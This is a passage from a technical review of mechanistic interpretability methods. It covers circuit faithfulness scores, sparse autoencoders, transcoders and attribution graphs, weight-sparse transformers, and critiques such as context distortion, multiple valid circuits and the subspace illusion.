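The usual faithfulness ratio becomes unstable here, because it divides by the difference between the model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts, and on a single prompt that difference can be tiny. In one example the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit scored 0.10. The ratio was 2.15, although the circuit favoured the right answer and the model did not. Wu and Barez therefore use

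NDF = 1 − min( |(model − circuit) / (model − corrupted)|, 1 ),

which they call normalized deviation faithfulness. It always lies between 0 and 1, penalises a circuit equally for scoring too high or too low, and gives 0 in this example.

Existing search methods also work less well on a single prompt than on a whole task. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's task circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the name task, but its circuits for single prompts recovered less than 50% on average. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the gradients, which averages out over a dataset but not within one prompt, and to the methods ignoring interactions between edges. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, EAP-IG had to include about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before it beat a random choice of edges.

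They noticed that a search on a paraphrase sometimes finds a small circuit that works on the original prompt, even when a search on the original fails, so they generate several candidate circuits and keep the most faithful one. With this method, 1.3% of a model's edges recovered about 60% of its performance on an MMLU question on average. The earlier need for 100,000 edges was therefore largely due to the search failing to find smaller circuits. But selecting from several candidates by how well they match a single number makes a lucky match more likely, so the circuit needs testing with further interventions before it is treated as the reason for the answer.

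### Searches on larger models

The benchmark's largest model has 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and Wang tested their corrections on models of up to 9 billion. They estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 days of processor time per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 processors to run Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, the largest model in any of these studies, which has 13 billion parameters and 3,872,820 edges.

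The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt contained instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When it contained worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, and those edges alone reached 72.5% with instructions and 68.25% with examples, so the model probably uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

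The function of that machinery is still mostly unknown. Bhaskar and colleagues examined a small region of the circuit by hand and formed a conjecture about it. The search reduced nearly four million edges to about a thousand, but it did not show what information any of the remaining edges carries.

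## How are circuits described when neurons have no single meaning?

To find out what information a connection carries, a researcher needs to know what the parts at each end respond to. Whole attention heads and MLPs are poor units for this because each does many unrelated jobs. Single neurons, the hidden units of an MLP, are smaller, but most have no single meaning either. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

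### Superposition

The usual explanation for neurons without a single meaning is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here means a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others. This overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present at once.

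Suppose a network has two units to record three properties of a text: whether it contains French, computer code or legal language. It could assign each property one of three directions at 120 degrees to one another, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and add up the directions of the properties that are present. To read a property back, it takes the dot product of the two units' values with that property's direction and applies ReLU.

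| Properties present | Units 1 and 2 | French, code, legal as read back |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Code | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Legal | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and code | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one property is present, it is recovered perfectly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Unit 1 has the same value for code as for legal language, so anyone who looked only at that unit would struggle to say what it represents.

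The hypothesis is still unproven for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. A simpler reason not to expect single coordinates in the residual stream to be meaningful is that no operation there treats them differently from any other set of directions, so training does not favor lining features up with them.

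### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions and only a few are present at once, it should be possible to recover them from a large enough collection of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The vector f has one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary, which usually has many more features than x has numbers. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the active features. The function σ, often ReLU, keeps the entries of f from being negative. Training minimises

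‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f),

where S is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

S was originally the sum of the entries of f, which also shrinks the activations of features that are present. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two later variants that avoid this. TopK SAEs keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, leave values above it unchanged and set the others to zero.

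An SAE that used the three directions from the table as its dictionary, with ReLU and no constants, would exactly reconstruct the activation of a text with one property. For a text with both French and code, it would return (0.25, 0.43), which is half of the true activation. Real SAEs also have a reconstruction error, and any explanation built on the features leaves out whatever the model stores in that error.

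The training produces directions without names, so researchers or language models label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Such a label is based on correlation, like the output of a probe, and can be a bad guide to what happens when someone changes the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a correlational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

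Guo and colleagues removed single features in four combinations of model and SAE and tested two ways of predicting the direction of the effect. When removal had any effect, predictions based on the model's gradients were right 91–97% of the time. Predictions based on how the feature's activation varied with the output were right only 17–35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Researchers who want to know what a feature does therefore need to examine its connections to later parts of the network as well as the texts that activate it.

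### From features to circuits

In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, the forerunner of the method described below, which use SAE features instead of heads and neurons as the nodes of a circuit. They used attribution patching to estimate which features mattered. The resulting circuits had more meaningful parts but were very large. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, put them at thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

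MLPs cause much of the difficulty in describing circuits. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. How strongly a feature before an MLP affects one after it therefore depends on the rest of the input.

Transcoders avoid this by replacing the MLP's computation. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input x and tries to produce the MLP's output:

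f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec,

with the training loss

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ S(f).

The circuit description uses a few active features instead of many neurons, and a researcher can calculate the direct connection from one feature to a later one by multiplying weights.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a full method on this idea at the AI company Anthropic. They use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ is the output of that layer's MLP, then

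a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ.

The loss is

Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖w_ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i),

where a_ℓ,i is the activation of feature i at layer ℓ, w_ℓ,i contains all its output weights, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strong they are.

Letting features write to several layers makes the circuits shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version put them all in the first layer. However, training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on an H100 processor for a model with 9 billion parameters.

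Substituting these features for all the MLPs gives a replacement model that can run by itself. The largest version built for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the easy ones.

Agreement on half of such prompts is too low for explaining individual answers, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. It starts from the replacement model and makes three changes:

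1. It fixes every attention pattern at the values the original model had on this prompt.
2. It does the same for the rescaling step in each layer.
3. It adds an error term to each MLP output, equal to the difference between what the original MLP produced and what the features reconstructed.

The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. Fixing the attention patterns and rescaling also makes the direct effect of each feature on later ones linear. This makes it possible to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

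A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) sums the weights along every direct route from s to t. The edges into a feature add up to the total input it receives before its threshold applies.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 counts as 0.2. With A now standing for the matrix of rescaled edges and I for the identity matrix, the total over paths of every length is

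A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The reduced graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so they group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model. They change a feature's activation, usually by flipping its sign, insert the result into that model's MLP outputs, and compare the effects with the graph's edges. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the later feature changed when they removed the earlier one.

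### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

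The attribution graph contained two parallel paths to the word "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate a group of features that promotes "Austin". The other was a shortcut that did not go through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the feature labels and groups before they measured any effects on the original model. They then suppressed one group at a time:

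- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those promoting "Austin", but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals in general. The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the groups that promote capitals and "Austin", and left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

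The researchers then ran a stricter test. If the answer depends on an intermediate step that represents the state, replacing that step should change the answer to match. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

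The swap is good evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect "Sacramento". But the swap does not measure how much of the normal answer comes from that route and how much from the memorised link.

This case was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. Even in those cases, the diagrams cover only a small part of what the model does. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later replicated and extended the work on other models in a collaboration across five organisations.

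Some of the failures follow from how the method works. Because it holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B when asked which year World War II ended, with options A to C. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a model sometimes gives an answer because one feature has suppressed another.

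### A surrogate inside the method

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which is a surrogate for the original. This surrogate is more detailed than LIME's because it approximates the output of every MLP as well as the final answer, but it is still made by fitting a simpler model to values computed by the original. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classes SAEs with LIME and SHAP as methods that rely on an approximation of the model.

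The error terms guarantee that the replacement model matches the original exactly on each prompt, so the match is no evidence that the approximation is good. A replacement model whose features were all useless would match too, and its graph would consist of error terms. The approximation should be judged by how much of the graph depends on error terms. In the largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features reconstructed the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 22%. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

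Even a small error would not show that a transcoder has found the network's own mechanism. Network B from the lending example starts from income and cancels the approval if debt is high. A transcoder trained to imitate B's hidden layer on the four binary inputs can do so with no error using a single feature, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). But that feature is network A, which adds up the two favourable signs. Its activations over the four inputs sum to 1, while those of B's own units sum to 3, so the sparsity penalty would favour the wrong mechanism.

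The usual intervention would not expose the mistake. Turning the feature off for the applicant (1, 1) removes its contribution from the layer's output and changes B's answer from 1 to 0, as the graph predicts, but it leaves u and v unchanged. Interventions of this kind can show that later layers respond to a feature as predicted, but they provide little evidence about how the MLP produced it. Testing an input outside the training data, such as (0.5, 0.5), would reveal the difference.

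Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still work by other means. They therefore also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. (Other researchers have measured or certified such gaps with formal methods, which a later section covers.)

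Their case studies used looser checks. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, looked at the direction of the effects, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Their technique also holds activations fixed within that range, so some of the agreement with the graph is automatic. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answers, such as the change to "Sacramento", the most important evidence.

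Human labels are a further source of error. When the researchers checked arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as harmful requests, are probably less reliable, and nobody can check those exhaustively.

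### Different dictionaries for the same model

Several different sets of features might each describe a model faithfully. Early SAE work raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's "true" features. Leask and colleagues tested this on SAEs of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

They first compared the two smallest SAEs, which had 768 and 1,536 features. They counted a feature in the larger SAE as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature direction in the smaller one. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) were new, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the new features to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so they carried information that it had missed.

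Features were much more similar between SAEs of the same size, where 94% had a close match. The results therefore depend mostly on dictionary size, which the researcher chooses.

Besides filling gaps, a larger dictionary can add features for combinations of properties that the network stores separately. In the example with French, code and legal language, someone could add a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), for texts with both French and code, and give every feature a threshold of 0.5. This dictionary would rebuild the first four rows of the table exactly, with only one active feature in each. The sparsity penalty therefore favors a separate feature for the combination, although the network stores only three properties.

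Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE approximated each direction as a combination of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts including science, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features may not be simple combinations.

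Circuit tracing has the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but there was none. Each relevant feature covered only some contexts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Grouping the features by hand makes the graph readable but requires another subjective choice. Two analysts could give different accounts of the same computation without either being wrong, as long as both predicted the effects of interventions.

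### Training networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers whose own neurons are easier to interpret, so they did not need to learn a dictionary. The models resemble GPT-2 and learn from Python code. After each training step, all but the largest weights in every matrix are set to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is left, so each neuron has only a few incoming and outgoing connections. The models also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

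The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it when every other node was mean-ablated (held at its average activation). A node is a neuron, a residual stream channel or an attention head, and an edge is a nonzero weight. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

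The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the position where the string ends. The neurons and channels involved have 41 edges in total, 9 of which belong to this circuit. With so few edges, the researchers think it might be possible to find such a circuit without choosing a task first.

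Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head applies a threshold to the average. This explanation leads to the risky prediction that in a very long nested list, the average will fall too low and the model will close only one bracket. The full model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused an error in the sparse model, as the explanation implies.

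These explanations are unusually complete, but the researchers chose circuits that seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and related parts that the explanation omits have another 1,217. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Using a larger model improves both, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, partly because current processors are built for dense matrices. The researchers therefore do not expect sparse models to match the most capable ones.

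They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, training the two together with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single mark where a double one was correct. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Used this way, the sparse model is a surrogate for the ordinary one and, as with other surrogates, the explanation needs proof that the two models work alike.

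*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for an explanation of each weight by itself, because a circuit describes a weight's role on only one set of inputs, and the same weight may do something different in another circuit. The study tested OpenAI's sparse model for code, a pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and the ordinary model Pythia-70m. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the study's checks, far more than in the ordinary models. Extending this to ordinary models would first require a way to rewrite their weights in interpretable units, which researchers have not yet found.

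## Do the usual tests show that a circuit is the real mechanism?

The evidence for most of the circuits described so far, including those found by automatic methods, is a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full model's output after researchers ablate everything else. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worse of two circuits of the same size gets the better score fairly often.

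### Context distortion

The parts inside a circuit still take input from parts outside it. Replacing the outside parts therefore changes what the circuit computes, and Geng and colleagues call this change context distortion. Suppose a unit in the circuit computes ReLU(s + c − 1), where s is the signal the circuit carries, either 0 or 1, and c is an input from outside the circuit that equals 1 on every ordinary prompt. In the intact model, the unit outputs s. If the experimenter sets c to zero, the unit outputs 0 whatever s is, and the circuit looks broken. A rival circuit that carries a less accurate signal but doesn't depend on c would then score higher.

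To find out how often this matters, the researchers gave each circuit two scores:

- Faithfulness is the negative KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, averaged over 100 prompts. The parts outside the circuit undergo resampling, mean or zero ablation.
- Behaviour is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model on 100 different prompts, always under resampling. (For the task of completing a range of years, it is how often the answer is valid.)

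A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better behaviour score has the worse faithfulness score. Both circuits in a pair have the same size, since a larger circuit would tend to do better anyway.

Four of the tasks have circuits that people found by hand in pretrained language models: the name task, ranges of years, Python documentation and acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of small transformers that Gupta and colleagues built around known circuits.

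The researchers first made variants of the known circuits by replacing anywhere from one part to three quarters of the parts with parts from outside the circuit. Under resampling, the score misranked 0.7% to 16.3% of the pairs of variants in each of the fourteen tasks. No search method had produced these variants, so the errors came from the score. The next table covers circuits that four search methods found on the language-model tasks. Each cell gives the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, how many percentage points of behaviour the favoured circuit lost on average.

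| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP (learned masks) | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The losses under resampling are small. Each behaviour score comes from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so one point is about three answers in 300. Some of these misrankings are probably near-ties. The two scores also measure different things, since a tiny change in probability can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. Zero ablation is harder to defend, because it misranked 53.4% of pairs among the variants of the circuit for ranges of years, and the favoured circuit lost 25.5 points on average.

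To test whether context distortion was the cause, the researchers chose 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits alone and restored the original values of some outside connections, trying up to 50 selections of connections for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets. Restoring most of the connections brings both circuits close to the full model, so a changed ranking is not very surprising in that case. Better evidence comes from the 60 pairs in which restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically 17 connections into a single node. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored values may carry information that the circuit could not compute by itself, so this procedure can diagnose an error but cannot replace the faithfulness score.

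Their measure has limits too. It tests behaviour under resampling, which also distorts the context, and a circuit can give the right answers through a mechanism the model doesn't use. InterpBench shows that this is a practical concern. In nine of its ten tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model more often, on average, than the known circuit did. These circuits may contain most of the true mechanism plus some extra components that help, but we can't determine this from the behaviour score alone. Their study therefore shows that faithfulness is an unreliable guide to behaviour, but leaves open how well faithfulness or behaviour tracks the mechanism.

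### Several circuits that all pass

A better score would still not show which circuit is the real mechanism if many circuits got full marks. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in the tiny exclusive-or network described earlier. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, so they could run every possible subnetwork by itself. To find the possible readings of each circuit that worked, they went through it layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted each unit's activations. They also located two algorithms in the network, which were only two of the 56 logical formulas for exclusive-or that a network of this depth could implement.

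The researchers then trained many more networks, with two to five units per hidden layer. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and a set of units rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. Preferring the simplest explanation still did not identify a unique one.

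A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, gave a similar result. It was too big to search completely, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these could complete any working circuit in the earlier layers.

The circuit counts come from a lenient test that deletes everything outside the circuit and checks only the output. Further interventions would rule out some of these circuits, as they did in the earlier example with units P and Q. The matches between algorithms and units are more worrying because they had already passed interchange interventions.

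Later studies examined whether the multiplicity of circuits matters in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five sets in five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, which could easily be read as evidence that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

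Swapping the circuits between bands showed otherwise. Edges found for only one band also helped on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Interchange interventions between bands also worked. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy under one cue and to answer from memory under another. In six of these models, ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model, and the tests detected it.

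At least some of the multiplicity is therefore harmless, because the different circuits describe the same computation. This does not resolve the problem raised by Méloux and colleagues, who found different algorithms as well as different edges, but it suggests that counting circuits exaggerates it. The Pythia result covers the copying task and a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, and the tests could not detect differences in how the models use particular token positions or features inside a component.

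Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible analysis choices and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative sufficient groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Nobody yet has a general way to predict whether a new circuit will have such alternatives.

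### The subspace illusion

Researchers who look for a feature as a direction in activation space often patch only that direction. If h_b is the activation on the input being changed (the base), h_s the activation on the other input (the source), and d a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h_b + (d · h_s − d · h_b) d.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction d for which this patch produces the desired output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work even when the network never uses that direction to carry the information.

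Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, whose values are (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 2 · 0 + x = x. They call the first unit disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it never does. Only the third unit carries the signal. The table shows what happens when the base is 1 and the source is 5.

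| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First and second combined, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching the combined direction works as well as patching the true one. The disconnected unit's value differs between the inputs, and the patch writes part of that difference into the dormant unit. The network never does this by itself.

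Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in an MLP that the hand-built circuit leaves out. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights cancel, which can't affect the MLP's output. A direction that carries the signal should work about as well without this part, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

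Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about the geometry of a network, and say that well-supported cases would be evidence of hidden causal structure. They also doubt the evidence, because the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components usually contribute to the same signal. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn a direction from a single pair of facts and did not test it on others.

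Their most technical objection is that the third unit in the toy network also fails the test. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output weights cancel leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that this keeps only 20% of the effect. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and they used the shortened vector without rescaling it. Once it is rescaled, the output is 5 and the whole effect remains. The same is true of the combined direction, because removing the cancelled part from either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. The test can distinguish between directions in GPT-2's MLPs because they have 768 outputs instead of one.

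Researchers have to test how often real experiments find unused pathways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which can activate hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four pretrained models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' behavior, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them.

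On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search (DAS) relied mainly on the planted pathways when these pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range. Checking whether the patched activation looked unusual did not help identify these cases. On this task, the interventions that succeeded by the wrong route tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

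In the same models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary interventions relied on units outside their normal range. The exception was a restricted form of DAS that had to avoid the most obvious directions, for which about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. These results suggest that the problem is rare in ordinary use, but the check misses nearly all wrong-route successes when every unit stays within its normal range. It detected at most 2.6% of them in that case, compared with 80–94% when planted pathways pushed units out of range.

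A simpler warning sign is that patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of patching each perpendicular direction separately add up to the effect of patching everything. One direction can therefore exceed the total only if others move the output the opposite way. In the toy network, replacing all three units moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching only along roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) moves it to 9.3.

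The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to find such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. They point out that even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted has an excess, because patching that direction alone reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole stream. The direction may still be the right one, but its larger effect is not evidence for that.

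### Unstated assumptions

Each of these problems breaks an assumption needed to infer a mechanism from a test result. Lin and Liu (2026) call these identification assumptions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Activation patching assumes, among other things, that the patch activates no dormant pathway and that the chosen parts include every route by which the network produces the behaviour.

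Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers supported a causal claim with a validation score, such as faithfulness, without separately stating what would make that inference valid. Three more did so partly. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished the score from the conditions for a valid inference.

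They also had two people code 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for the assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text, so finding none in 30 is weak evidence about the full papers. The coders also agreed only modestly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

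The ten papers were hand-picked and coded by one person, and some of the judgements look harsh. For instance, the audit records no test that could have refuted the name circuit, but Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit failed their own completeness test, and they checked a prediction about prompts that repeat both names.

The proposed rule is reasonable even if the audit can't show how common the problem is. Authors would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, on what basis. In the main text, they would list their assumptions with the evidence for each, say how to test them or what would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. For the name circuit, the assumption that the 26 heads cover every route would have appeared next to the completeness result that contradicts it. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections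 could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests.

### What a good test now includes

Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving. No single protocol is generally accepted, but the studies above suggest several checks that a convincing circuit should pass.

Researchers should test a circuit on inputs they did not use to find it. This matters most for anything learned by gradient descent, because a direction fitted to one pair of facts may have no effect on another pair. Testing on a different kind of input also helps, as in the Pythia study, which moved circuits between rare and common words.

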